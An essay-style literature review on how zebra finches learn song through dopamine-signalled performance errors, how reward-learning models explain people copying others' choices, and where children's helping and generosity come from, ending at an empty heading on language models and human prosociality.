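A zebra finch's song consists of a few short sounds, or syllables, in a nearly fixed order. As Gadagkar explains in *Dopamine for performance evaluation* (2025), a young male memorises the song of an adult tutor, often his father, when he is about 20 to 40 days old. From about day 40 he babbles, much as a human infant does, and over the following weeks his sounds come to resemble the memorised song. The song becomes stable at about 90 days.

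The tutor does not have to be there while the young bird practises. Qi (2024), in *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, notes that white-crowned sparrows can begin practising eight to ten months after they memorise a song. But the learner has to hear himself sing. In 1965 Konishi showed that sparrows deafened between memorising and practising developed impaired songs.

Young birds also learn different songs from different tutors. When Makoto Araki and colleagues had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches, the young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but separated them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. As in a two-action task, changing the demonstrator changed what the observer did, so the form of the syllables must have come from the tutor. The timing seems to be largely inborn.

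Reproducing a song syllable by syllable is imitation in the sense of copying form, because the sound is the form of the action. One could call it emulation, since the bird has to discover for himself which muscle commands produce the sound, but a bird practising alone is not using the song to get a further result, like an open door, that a different song would achieve equally well. The case is less clear under the stricter definition of imitation that Heyes reports, which requires the same parts of the body to move in the same way.

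The correspondence problem is also easier for the finch than for a baby copying a facial expression. The finch can hear both his tutor and himself, so he can compare the two sounds directly. He still has to learn how to make his own sound more like the tutor's.

### Better or worse than expected

Many models of reward learning use this rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the learner's estimate of how good an action or option is, and r is the reward it has just brought. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards that reward. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old Q. The difference r − Q is the *prediction error*, which is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse.

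In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that neurons that release dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, seem to signal this error. They taught a monkey that juice would arrive one second after a light came on. The neurons fired more when the light came on unexpectedly and less when the juice didn't arrive.

A practising finch gets no juice, so r would have to come from how well his song matches the one he is trying to sing. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), tested whether dopamine neurons also signal this kind of error. While adult zebra finches sang, the researchers played a 50-millisecond sound over one particular syllable, so that the bird heard the syllable come out wrong. They did this at random, on average 44% of the times the bird sang that syllable.

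Of the 125 neurons they recorded in 26 birds, 17 responded to the distortion. Their firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by an average of 77% when the syllable was left undistorted, at the moment the distortion would have begun. The birds had apparently come to expect less of that syllable, so an ordinary version counted as a success. The team could confirm that 14 of the 125 neurons led to Area X, a brain region finches need to learn song, and 13 of those 14 signalled errors.

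In ten birds the team distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20%. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect 0.51 from the first syllable and 0.80 from the second, so clean versions should produce prediction errors of 0.49 and 0.20. Firing rose by 67% and 22%, which roughly fits the predicted pattern.

The rule also predicts that distortion will reduce firing more for the rarely distorted syllable, but the drops were about the same for both. Dopamine neurons in mammals likewise respond less precisely to the size of bad surprises than to the size of good ones, perhaps because a neuron that fires slowly has little room to slow down further.

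There is good evidence that these neurons evaluate the bird's own performance, rather than just registering a dislike of distorted sound. They did not respond differently when the researchers played distorted and undistorted songs to birds that were not singing. In 2022 Duffy and colleagues also found that the neurons' firing followed natural variations in undistorted song. These results come from adults that had already learned their songs, so they don't show that young birds learn this way.

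### Young birds at practice

In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in Area X while six young males practised alone, from 61 to 100 days of age. The birds had lived with their parents until about 47 days of age, long enough to memorise a song. For each of 25 syllables, the researchers calculated how close every attempt came to the bird's own adult version and compared that score with the average for the previous 11 attempts.

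Dopamine increased after the best 10% of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables, and decreased after the worst 10% for all 25. Kasdin and colleagues also found that a good attempt produced less dopamine if the recent ones were good too. The learning rule predicts this because updating Q after every attempt makes it an average in which older attempts count for less. With α = 0.2, the last attempt has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128.

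Earlier attempts affected the dopamine signal, which suggests that it did not reflect only the distance from a fixed target. Comparing each attempt with recent ones helps a beginner, because a slight improvement counts as a success even when the song is still far from the tutor's.

Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. Within groups of 150 attempts, the researchers identified the change in sound that went with the most dopamine. Over the next several hundred attempts, the song tended to move in that direction.

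This evidence has a weakness, because the researchers measured quality against the bird's own adult song, not the tutor's. If dopamine strengthens whatever sound it follows, the adult song will consist of sounds that dopamine followed, whether or not they resemble the tutor's. Kasdin and colleagues partly answer this by showing that when a bird was adding an element of the tutor's syllable to his own, more dopamine followed attempts that contained the element than attempts without it. Hisey and colleagues had found in 2018 that young birds made significantly worse copies of their tutor's song after losing the neurons that supply Area X with dopamine.

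Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, also found that dopamine tracked the quality of each attempt. Their method, which Qi's thesis describes in detail, used a neural network trained to estimate a bird's age from a single syllable. A syllable with a higher estimated age counted as a more mature attempt. The estimates varied widely within a day, but their average rose by about one day for each day that passed.

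Qi then blocked one type of dopamine receptor in Area X for a day in seven young birds. Their 15 syllables matured significantly less than on the day before, even after allowing for how much the birds sang. The amount of singing did not change significantly, though a modest change could easily go undetected in seven birds. The birds seem to have kept practising but learned less from it.

It is less clear why the birds practise. Qi and colleagues found that brain areas involved in producing song also raise dopamine in Area X, through another chemical messenger, acetylcholine. Learning requires acetylcholine too, but its level did not vary with the quality of the song. Singing may therefore be somewhat rewarding even when it goes badly. But if this reward were the main reason the birds practised, one might expect blocking the dopamine receptors to reduce their singing more noticeably.

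The best evidence that dopamine causes changes in song comes from adult birds. In 2018 two groups used light to activate the neurons that supply dopamine to Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a particular pitch, and the bird began to sing more at that pitch. Reducing the activity of the same neurons had the opposite effect. Kasdin and colleagues say that a similar experiment on particular syllables in young birds is still needed to show that dopamine causes natural song learning.

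### How trial and error can produce a faithful copy

A model that Fee and Goldberg proposed in 2011 explains how the bird could turn these signals into a better song:

1. One brain area signals which moment of the song the bird has reached.
2. Another adds variation, so that the syllable comes out slightly differently each time.
3. When both signals reach the same cell in Area X, they leave a temporary trace of which variation occurred at which moment.
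4. If the syllable sounds better than expected, dopamine strengthens the connection with that trace, and the bird becomes more likely to repeat the variation at that moment. If it sounds worse, the connection weakens.

Much of this model remains to be tested, but it shows why imitation and reward learning are compatible. The tutor's song determines which sounds count as good, and the bird learns by trial and error which muscle commands produce them. Two finches with different tutors can therefore learn in the same way but sing different songs.

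*Correctness is its own reward*, a 2025 paper, argues that such learners must construct their own reward function because nobody else scores their attempts. This resembles Triesch's hypothesis that an internal reward for matching a tutor drives imitation in general. The finches are strong evidence that a brain can learn to copy in roughly this way. But they use a specialised set of brain areas for song, so we can't assume that a child copying two taps on a box learns the same way.

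The bird's standard for a good performance can also change with his audience. In 2023 Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues found that the dopamine error signals shrank when adult males sang to a female. Her calls triggered dopamine instead, especially when they overlapped with his song. Other studies suggest that feedback from females helps young males copy their tutors more accurately. A finch can learn without outside rewards, but other birds' responses may still influence what he learns.

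### When someone else's choice acts as a reward

The same learning rule can describe how people copy choices. Suppose a woman is new to a town with two cafés, A and B, and gives each a value of 0.5. She sees a colleague go into café A on three days, but never learns whether he liked it. If she treats each of his visits as a reward of 1, and her learning rate is 0.2, her value for café A changes like this:

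- 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6
- 0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.68
- 0.68 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.744

Here the colleague's choice acts as a *pseudo-reward*. The woman has received nothing, but her estimate rises as if she had. Models often turn such values into choices with the formula

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

where P(A) is the probability of choosing A, Q_A and Q_B are the two values, and β determines how strongly the values influence the choice. With β = 5, her chance of choosing café A rises from 50% to 77%.

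Alternatively, watching him could bias only her next decision. Both cafés would keep a value of 0.5, but the colleague's last visit would give café A a temporary advantage. This *decision-bias* model could also predict a 77% chance of choosing A on her next outing, but the chance would return to 50% on the outing after that.

The two models therefore differ most after the demonstrator has gone. In the pseudo-reward model, the woman still prefers café A if her colleague leaves town, because its value stays at 0.744 until her own experience changes it. One disappointing visit, with a reward of 0, would lower the value to 0.595, and a second would lower it to 0.476.

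Najar and colleagues tested these models on 24 people in one experiment and 44 in another. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which was more likely to win them a point. On some trials they saw which symbol another player had chosen, but not whether that player had won. Participants believed this player was another participant, but a computer made the choices. A "skilled" player picked the better symbol 80% of the time, and an "unskilled" one 20%.

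Participants sometimes saw several of the other player's choices in a row, or took several turns in a row themselves. If watching biased only the next decision, people should have matched the other player more on their first turn afterwards than on their second, but their choices did not fit this prediction. Even an improved decision-bias model, which let several observations add up in a temporary memory, could not explain how long the influence lasted.

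When the player was skilled, the pseudo-reward model best explained the choices of an estimated 90% of participants in the first experiment and nearly all in the second. It was also the best model for a majority of another 302 people, though a smaller one, at about 53%. With an unskilled player, a model that ignored the player's choices usually did best. This is good evidence that watching a competent player can affect people's choices for more than a moment.

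In a third model, people work out the other player's preferences and consult them when they choose. This model also predicted a lasting influence, so persistence alone can't rule it out. Najar and colleagues preferred the pseudo-reward model because it fitted the choices better overall.

People gave more weight to their own wins and losses than to the other player's choices, even though the skilled player chose better. They also seemed to adjust how much they copied, and the researchers proposed that a learner trusts a player more when the player picks what the learner already prefers. This rule works if the learner's preferences are roughly right, but a beginner who prefers the wrong symbol would come to distrust an expert.

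The "pseudo-reward" may not reflect a wish to copy. The woman's estimate of café A could rise in the same way if she concluded from her colleague's visits that it probably serves good coffee, even if she had no wish to do as he does. Najar and colleagues acknowledge that their task can't distinguish a change in what people find rewarding from a change in an option's value or in the tendency to choose it. Researchers could test for a motive to copy by telling participants exactly how often each symbol wins, then checking whether another player's choice still sways them.

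Participants also had to select the other player's symbol themselves before the next trial could begin, so they might have repeated it later only because they had just selected it. This explanation is less likely because the main result held when the models included a general tendency to repeat earlier choices. Participants saw which symbol the other player had chosen but not the hand movement, so the experiment concerns the copying of choices rather than imitation in the strict sense.

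### Copying the choice or inferring the goal

Suppose the colleague goes to café A because it has a garden. If the garden closes, a woman who copies his last choice will still go to A, while one who has worked out what he wants will expect him to switch to B, which also has a garden. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2020), in *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*, studied how people decide between these strategies. They combined models of people's choices with brain scans in two studies. The second tested whether the first result would hold up, and they published their plan for it in advance.

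They concluded that people use both strategies and adjust the balance between them. In simplified form, the chance of choosing café B is

w × E + (1 − w) × I

where E is the chance of choosing B by inferring the goal, I is the chance of choosing it by copying, and w is the weight on inference. Say E is 0.9 and I is 0.2. If the woman is fairly sure of her colleague's goal and w is 0.75, she chooses B about 73% of the time. If she is unsure and w is 0.25, she chooses it about 38% of the time.

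According to NeuroVault's description of the team's brain data, *Previous action NOT available* (2020), this balance depended only on the reliability of goal inference in the revised model. People relied on inference when it was reliable and copied when it was not. This may be one reason experiments on the same species can find both imitation and emulation.

In that revised model, copying meant repeating only the demonstrator's most recent choice, which is closer to a decision bias than to a lasting change in value. To reconcile such findings, Najar and colleagues suggest that people may infer goals when demonstrations are all they have to learn from, but let demonstrations change their own values when they are also winning and losing points themselves. This is plausible, but testing it would require varying only whether participants receive rewards of their own.

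### Where the value of copying comes from

The learning rule describes how a learner uses a reward, but doesn't explain why anything is rewarding. For a finch, the reward r seems to depend on how well his song matches the one he remembers. Researchers don't yet know how his brain stores that memory, compares it with each attempt or comes to treat a close match as good. Araki and colleagues found neurons in young zebra finches that responded selectively to their own species' song, so evolution probably supplied part of the standard a finch judges his song against. Males need a song to court females, which could explain why natural selection would favour birds that find accurate copying rewarding.

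The source is even less clear for people, because the pseudo-reward model simply assumes that a choice the learner has seen someone else make counts as a good outcome. Experience might teach a child that copying usually pays off. *Social learning through associative processes*, a 2019 paper, points out that company can also be rewarding. A child might therefore learn to do what others do because it keeps her close to them. But the same paper notes that a response triggered by the sight of others will not occur when the learner is alone. Explaining why a child keeps copying after everyone has left would require something more lasting, such as a changed value or a learned rule.

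In Albert Bandura's experiments, as Rigoli recounts, some children watched a person attack a doll without being rewarded or punished for it. These children later behaved more aggressively towards the doll than children who had watched nobody. We can't determine why from their behaviour alone. Seeing the attack may have made attacking more attractive, as a pseudo-reward would. The children may also have copied the movements automatically, or learned that hitting this doll was allowed.

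Some copying may not involve any change in value. Automatic imitation, for example, occurs in tasks that give people no reason to copy the movement they see. If people imitate only because they want to, then either they have some other motive in these tasks or automatic imitation isn't really imitation.

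## Where children's helping and giving come from

When a stranger drops a pen, a toddler will often pick it up and hand it back. She may have been born with a wish to help, or adults may have praised her so often for handing things over that she now does it for anyone. She may also be copying her father, who picks things up for people. An older child might also think that people ought to help. These four sources of prosociality can work together. Praise could strengthen an inborn wish to help, and her father's example could show her when to act on it. So we need to ask why a child helps, as well as what she has learned about helping.

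### Dropped markers and closed cabinets

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested whether 24 infants aged 18 months would help a man they had just met. He had trouble doing something in ten situations, such as when he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or bumped into closed cabinet doors with his hands full of magazines. Each situation also had a control version without the problem, where he threw the marker on the floor on purpose, for example. Every infant saw five situations with the problem and the other five without it. The man never asked for help, and infants who helped got no reward or praise.

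In six of the ten situations, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem than when he didn't. Chance would produce a significant result in only about one such test in 20. An infant who merely liked fetching markers should also have fetched the one he threw away. Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped at least once, and 84% of the helpful acts came within ten seconds, before the man had looked at the infant.

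The researchers gave similar tasks to three young, human-raised chimpanzees, with a caretaker they knew well as the person needing help. When she reached for things, all three fetched them significantly more often than in the control version. Out of 13 opportunities in each version, one chimpanzee fetched the object five times when she reached for it and never in the control version. The second fetched it ten times against three, and the third nine times against none. They did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. People had previously rewarded these chimpanzees for handing over objects they were already holding, though not for fetching things, so reward may have played some part.

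*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007), a larger study, found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person as much as human infants did, whether or not they got a reward. Chimpanzees also used a newly learned skill to let an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. Because chimpanzees copy so little, they are unlikely to have learned this from helpful people. They are also unlikely to have thought of it as a duty. Some tendency to help therefore probably doesn't depend on examples or norms.

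### Babies who choose a helper

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies prefer helpers even before they can help anyone themselves. The babies, aged six or ten months, watched a wooden character struggle to climb a hill. Another character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between these two, 26 of 28 babies reached for the helper.

Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. A collaboration called ManyBabies then ran the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. According to *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, ManyBabies tested 1,018 infants and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the social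 version, 49.34% preferred the helper. Even if only half of the 567 saw that version, the margin of error would be less than six percentage points, which rules out a preference close to the original one with this procedure.

Babies might still tell helpers from hinderers in other ways. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a 2026 paper, reports that infants looked more at the helper in a different scenario, involving a ball. It suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* notes that several earlier replications succeeded. But the hill experiment no longer provides much support for an inborn moral sense. It was always indirect evidence about helping, because a baby could want to help people without preferring others who do, or could prefer helpers simply because they are useful.

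### What twins can tell us

Researchers also look for inborn influences by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If r_I is the correlation between identical twins' scores and r_F the correlation between fraternal twins' scores, a simple estimate of how much genes contribute to differences between children is

2 × (r_I − r_F)

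and an estimate of how much growing up in the same family contributes is

2 × r_F − r_I

In 2006 Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin used a more elaborate version of this method on parents' ratings of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins. On average, the estimated genetic share rose from 0.32 at age two to 0.61 at age seven, while the family's share fell from 0.47 to 0.03. In the simple version, these shares would mean correlations of 0.79 for identical twins and 0.63 for fraternal twins at age two, and about 0.64 and 0.34 at age seven.

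These figures describe differences between children, so they don't show that kindness is mostly inborn by age seven. If every child were born with the same wish to help, it would add nothing to the genetic share. Nor would a norm taught by every family in a country add to the family's share, however much it affected children's behaviour. The figures also depend on parents' ratings, and parents may rate two-year-old twins alike because they haven't yet noticed how the twins differ.

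The low figure at age seven is evidence against the idea that children become about as kind as the parents they grow up watching. If watching parents were the main influence, twins in the same home should resemble each other more than their genes would predict.

### Toy cubes as payment

If toddlers helped only to get something, rewarding them should make them help more. *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) tested this with 36 German children. A woman at a desk repeatedly dropped things and couldn't reach them. In the first phase, each child helped her five times. Each time, she gave a third of the children a cube they could drop down a tube to make a jingling sound, and told them, "For this, you get a cube." She thanked and praised another third, and took the object from the rest without a word.

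In the second phase nobody got cubes or praise, and the children usually had to leave an attractive toy to help. Children who had earned cubes helped in 53% of trials, those who had been praised in 81%, and those who had received nothing in 89%. Both differences from the cube group were statistically significant, but with only 12 children in each group, the size of the drop is uncertain.

The learning rule that fits songbirds and café visits does not predict this. Suppose helping is worth 0.5 to a child in itself, and a cube raises that to 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, five rewarded acts raise her estimate of helping's value from 0.5 to 0.84. When the cubes stop, her estimate drifts back towards 0.5 but never falls below it. The rule therefore predicts that she will help at least as much as a child who never got a cube.

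Warneken and Tomasello explain the drop as an *overjustification effect*, in which someone rewarded for an activity she already liked comes to see it as a way of getting rewards. This can happen only if the child had some other motive to begin with. But disappointment might also cause the drop, since a child who expects a cube may not want to help a woman who has stopped giving them out. *Extrinsic rewards diminish costly sharing in 3-year-olds* addresses this in experiments with 96 children. Rewards again made children less willing to give something up to make an unfair division equal, and the researchers found that the children were not just retaliating against their partner for ending the rewards.

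An older experiment by Guttmann and colleagues seems to contradict these findings. More four- and five-year-olds helped when they were told they would get a reward for it. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* suggests that the results differ because this reward was promised beforehand rather than given afterwards. However, the woman with the cubes also offered rewards before the children helped. A simpler explanation is that Guttmann's team measured helping while a reward was available, and the other researchers measured it after the rewards had stopped. Rewards may increase helping while they are available and reduce it later.

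### Encouragement before 15 months

By 20 months, children have already had plenty of encouragement to help. *Happily Unhelpful* reports that parents often praise even the youngest helpers, including when the help makes things worse. Praise could therefore have influenced children even at this age.

In a 2017 experiment with 69 infants, Audun Dahl and colleagues tested whether encouragement increases helping. With half of the infants, an adult pointed out that somebody had dropped something and couldn't reach it, asked whether the infant wanted to help, and praised those who did. According to Science News' *How to help your toddler be helpful (with caveats)*, encouragement doubled how often infants aged 12 to 15 months helped, and they continued to help more for several trials after it stopped. Encouragement made no difference for infants aged 15 to 18 months.

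This is one of the few experiments to change how much infants help by changing their social experience, but we can't tell from it what the younger infants learned, because the adult explained the problem, suggested what to do and rewarded the infant for doing it, all at once. The infants may have wanted to join in from the start, and learned only that a hand stretched towards a pen is a chance to do so. That would explain why infants a few months older, who probably knew this already, gained nothing. It would also fit a later experiment by Warneken and Tomasello (2013), in which a parent's presence and encouragement did not change how much two-year-olds helped.

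Most studies of infant helping also begin with some play, to make the infant comfortable. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* cites an experiment by Barragan and Dweck in which infants helped far less when they had not first played with the experimenter. The stranger who drops something in these studies is therefore already somewhat familiar to the infant.

In *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) followed 273 infants outside the laboratory in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and northern England. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother asked hers to put three objects in a box, and the researchers rated how insistent she was from 0 to 3. For each extra point, the odds that the infant would put an object in the box were about 2.3 times as high, and the odds that the infant would hand a dropped object to an experimenter without being asked were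 about 1.5 times as high. Nearly all the British mothers explained and pleaded, but this did not predict helping among their infants.

A mother and her child share genes, and a mother may insist more if she knows it works, so we can't assume that insistence made the infants helpful. Insistence also doesn't explain the differences between the three places very well. Ugandan mothers were more insistent than British mothers, but British infants put more objects in the box. Infants in rural Uganda gave the experimenter the most help without being asked, while those in urban Uganda did not differ significantly from British infants.

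Expectations might matter more than instructions. Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and colleagues (2025) found in *Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK* that infants in rural Uganda helped more than infants in York. Over 85% of the Ugandan mothers expected their 18-month-olds to help in everyday life, compared with 35% of the English mothers. A Ugandan infant on a farm where everybody has chores presumably gets more practice at noticing what people need.

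### What adults do and what they preach

Adults also influence children by giving, or failing to give, in front of them. In 1970 James Bryan and Nancy Walbek had primary-school children watch an adult win prizes in a game and then either give some to charity or keep everything. The adult also urged the child to be generous or selfish, or talked about something neutral. How much the children later gave depended on whether the adult had given, and the preaching made no detectable difference.

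In a 1975 study of 140 children aged seven to eleven, Philippe Rushton found that an adult's example still influenced how much they gave about two months later. A generous mood alone would probably not last that long. But the children were playing the same game, so they may have remembered what to do with the winnings in that game without becoming more generous elsewhere.

What adults say can also affect how much children give. Other experimenters in the 1970s found that plain, firm instructions to give increased donations. A child learns less about what to do with five tokens from a general remark about how nice it is to share than from watching someone put two in a charity box.

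Peter Blake and colleagues (2016) had parents, instead of experimenters, set the example. Children aged three to eight in the United States and rural India watched their own parent give away either most of a set of treats or very few, then decided how many of their own to give. In both societies, children who saw a stingy parent gave less than children who saw no example. Seeing a generous parent increased giving only in India, and mainly among the older children.

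A bad example may work more widely than a good one because a child who would like to keep her sweets needs only to learn that keeping them is acceptable, whereas a generous example has to overcome that wish. If children adopted whatever value a parent's behaviour expressed, both examples should work about equally well. The American result looks more like children learning what they can get away with.

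Examples can influence toddlers too. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites research by Schuhmacher and colleagues in which seeing someone help made 16-month-olds more helpful. But the effect was specific to the task and depended on whether the infant had already interacted with the person in need. If seeing someone help had made the infants care more about people in general, they should also have helped more in other tasks.

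### When societies diverge

In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues had children and adults in six societies choose either to take one reward and give one to another person, or to take two and give the other person none. Younger children chose similarly in all six societies. In middle childhood, children's choices began to differ between societies and moved towards those of the adults around them.

A 2020 study by House and a larger team investigated why children's choices diverge between societies. In eight societies, the team asked adults which choice was right, and their answers predicted what other adults in the same society chose. Before making their own choices, children watched a video in which an adult said that the equal division was right and the selfish one wrong, or the reverse, or that both were fine. Children responded more to these messages as they got older, and this change was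 similar in all eight societies. It happened in middle childhood, the same period in which the societies' choices diverged.

So children seem to become interested in norms at a similar age everywhere, but then learn different norms. The timing fits this explanation well but can't prove it, because much else changes in middle childhood, such as how long children spend away from their parents. The videos provide more direct evidence, since the researchers randomly assigned what the adult said. They also show that telling children a rule can influence their giving when the rule covers the exact choice they face.

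A child can follow a norm about when to give and how much without caring about the person who benefits. In this experiment, the same willingness to follow rules could have made her more generous or more selfish, depending on which video she watched. Norms may also affect how children help more than whether they do. Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues found in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* (2026) that children in all six cultures helped other children, though in different ways.

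### Being copied and moving in time

Being copied can also make children more helpful, even when they have seen no kind act to imitate. In 2013, Malinda Carpenter, Johanna Uebel and Michael Tomasello tested 48 infants aged 18 months. An experimenter copied the movements of some infants but not others. Afterwards, either she or a different adult needed help. The infants she had copied were more likely to help either adult.

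The experimenter had copied whatever the infants happened to do, so she wasn't showing them how to be kind. Being copied seems to have created a social bond, or perhaps just put the infants in a good mood. The first explanation resembles the affiliative account of overimitation, in which children copy in order to belong (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025, *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*), except that here the child is the one being copied.

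Other hints of friendship may have a similar effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Evidence that Priming Affiliation Increases Helping Behavior in Infants* describes a 2009 study by Harriet Over and Carpenter in which eighteen-month-olds saw photographs of household objects with small dolls in the background. When the dolls faced each other, about three times as many infants spontaneously helped an adult as in the other groups.

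Moving in time with someone is related to being copied. Nguyen, Tunçgenç and colleagues (2025), in *Motor synchrony, social learning and closeness in group play settings*, review experiments in which an adult held 14-month-olds and bounced them either in time or out of time with another adult. Infants who were bounced in time helped that other adult more. They also helped her friends more, but not people unconnected with her, so a general good mood is a less likely explanation here than it is for the effect of being copied. In some experiments with older children, however, rhythmic play made them more helpful whether or not they moved in time with each other.

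Nguyen and colleagues tried to extend these results to 75 children with an average age of five and a half. Each child clapped and tapped to a beat with two women. The child and one woman heard the same tempo, either 100 or 130 beats a minute, and the second woman heard the other. The child then divided five stickers between the women. Thirty-four children gave more to the woman on the same beat and 40 gave more to the other. The children were also no more likely to copy useless actions by the woman on the same beat.

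This is weak evidence against the earlier findings, because the children failed to keep time. On a measure of synchrony from 0 to 1, they scored 0.63 with the woman on the same beat and 0.62 with the other. In a pilot study where children clapped with one adult at a time, the scores were 0.84 and 0.45. The test also measured favouritism rather than generosity, since all five stickers were meant for the two women. If clapping had made the children more generous to everybody, the researchers could not have detected it.

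The evidence on being copied is also thin, in this case because it depends heavily on one experiment with infants. Among adults, Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton found in 2016 that being copied by a virtual character did little to increase trust or rapport. Being copied or moving in time with someone can plausibly make young children more helpful for a while, but nobody has shown that either has a lasting effect on how much they care about others.

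### Did we learn to feel for others?

Heyes argues that much of what people regard as inborn kindness is learned, in the same way she thinks imitation is. In *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes* (2018), she applies this to the automatic kind of empathy, in which seeing or hearing someone's emotion makes us feel it too. A baby in distress hears itself cry, so it can learn to associate the sound of crying with the feeling of distress. Later, another baby's cry brings on that feeling. Babies can learn a similar link for faces when their parents copy their expressions, because they then see a happy face while they feel happy.

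Newborn babies are a problem for this account. Grace Martin and Russell Clark reported in 1982 that calm newborns often cried when they heard a recording of another newborn crying, but hardly ever at a recording of their own crying. If babies learn the link from their own cries, their own cry should upset them most. Heyes could reply that a strange cry is just a more unpleasant or surprising noise, and that crying at it isn't yet empathy. That reply seems fair, but researchers would need to test it with other noises that are equally unpleasant and surprising.

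In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), Heyes makes a similar case about norms, challenging the view of many researchers that people inherit mental processes specialised for learning and following social rules. She divides normative behaviour into complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. General processes that other animals share, such as reward learning, can account for some of this behaviour. She thinks children develop explicit thinking about what people ought to do through conversations and other interactions with people who already think that way.

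Defenders of a specialised norm psychology can point out that children's response to norms develops similarly in the eight societies House's team studied. But adults in all eight presumably tell children what is right and wrong, so shared experience could produce the same pattern. A 2016 study by Marco Schmidt and colleagues offers more direct evidence. Three-year-olds who had seen a stranger perform an action just once, with no sign that it was a rule, objected when a puppet did it differently. Children seem to look for norms that nobody has taught them. But a three-year-old has already heard thousands of remarks about how one does things, and may have learned from them to expect rules everywhere.

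Heyes's account of empathy also leaves some motives inborn, since a baby doesn't have to learn to dislike distress. The baby learns to feel distress when someone else cries. This might give a child a reason to comfort a crying friend, but she could relieve her distress just as well by leaving the room. Something else must explain why she stays, perhaps experience with comforting or an innate social drive of the kind that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes.

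### From helping to caring

It is possible to help without caring. Dahl and Paulus (2019), in *From Interest to Obligation*, reserve the word "altruistic" for acts that someone does out of concern for another's welfare, as an end in itself. They propose that children get there in four steps:

1. In the first year, infants like doing things with people.
2. In the first half of the second year, they increasingly like to see others' actions completed.
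3. Late in the second year, they become concerned when others are upset.
4. From about three, they begin to judge that people should or shouldn't help.

On this view, the 18-month-olds who handed back the marker may have been joining in a game or finishing an interrupted action. *The Social Origins of Human Prosociality* likewise concludes that children first help without intending to benefit others, and develop that intention over their second year.

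Several findings suggest that young children's helping may not always come from concern for others' welfare. Dahl and Paulus cite a study in which children of about one and a half helped a sad experimenter no more than one with a neutral expression. At that age, children who often fetch things are also not especially likely to comfort people. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, infants lifted a moving object over a barrier it seemed unable to cross, and did so more often than in a control condition. It is hard to see how concern for the object's welfare could explain this.

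The evidence against early caring is not conclusive. A toddler who already hands back almost everything has little room to help more when the person looks sad, and she may care about people without yet recognising who needs help most. An infant might also treat an object that seems to want something as if it were a person.

Few experiments try to detect the motive itself. In 2012 Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured the pupils of 36 two-year-olds, because pupils widen when a person is aroused or concerned. The children saw an adult who couldn't reach something. Some children could help, others had to watch while someone else helped, and the rest saw nobody help. Their pupils were smaller after the adult got help than when no help came, and it made no difference who helped. A child who wanted thanks, praise or a game with the adult should not have been satisfied when somebody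 else helped.

This is roughly how we would expect a child who cares about the outcome for the adult to react. But a child in the second of Dahl and Paulus's steps, who only wants the action completed, would relax too. An experimenter could separate the two motives by having the adult reach for something that would hurt her. A child who cares about her welfare should want the attempt to fail.

Other evidence makes it less likely that toddlers help mainly for approval. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) notes that toddlers, unlike preschoolers and adults, help regardless of whether anyone is watching or thanks them. In *Giving Leads to Happiness in Young Children*, children under two looked happier when they gave treats to a puppet than when they received treats, and happiest when they gave away their own. How enthusiastically the puppet reacted didn't affect how happy they looked. Giving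 was evidently rewarding for these children, but this doesn't show whether they enjoyed the puppet's good fortune or the act of giving.

All these studies test whether a child cares. To find out what made her care, researchers would have to change a child's experience and then look for help that no one had demonstrated, requested or rewarded, preferably in a new situation and weeks later. The experiments on adults' examples mostly gave children another chance to do the same thing. The infants whom an experimenter had copied did help a second adult, but they were tested only minutes later.

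The closest evidence on how children come to care is a small 1979 study in which Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and Robert King had mothers record what happened when their toddlers hurt someone or saw someone upset. The children of mothers who explained with feeling how the other person had been hurt were more likely to try to comfort people or make amends. Such explanations might teach a child to care by drawing her attention to the victim rather than to a rule or a punishment. But these mothers may also have been more empathic, and may have passed this on to their children through their genes or other everyday behavior.

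## Whether language models inherit human prosociality

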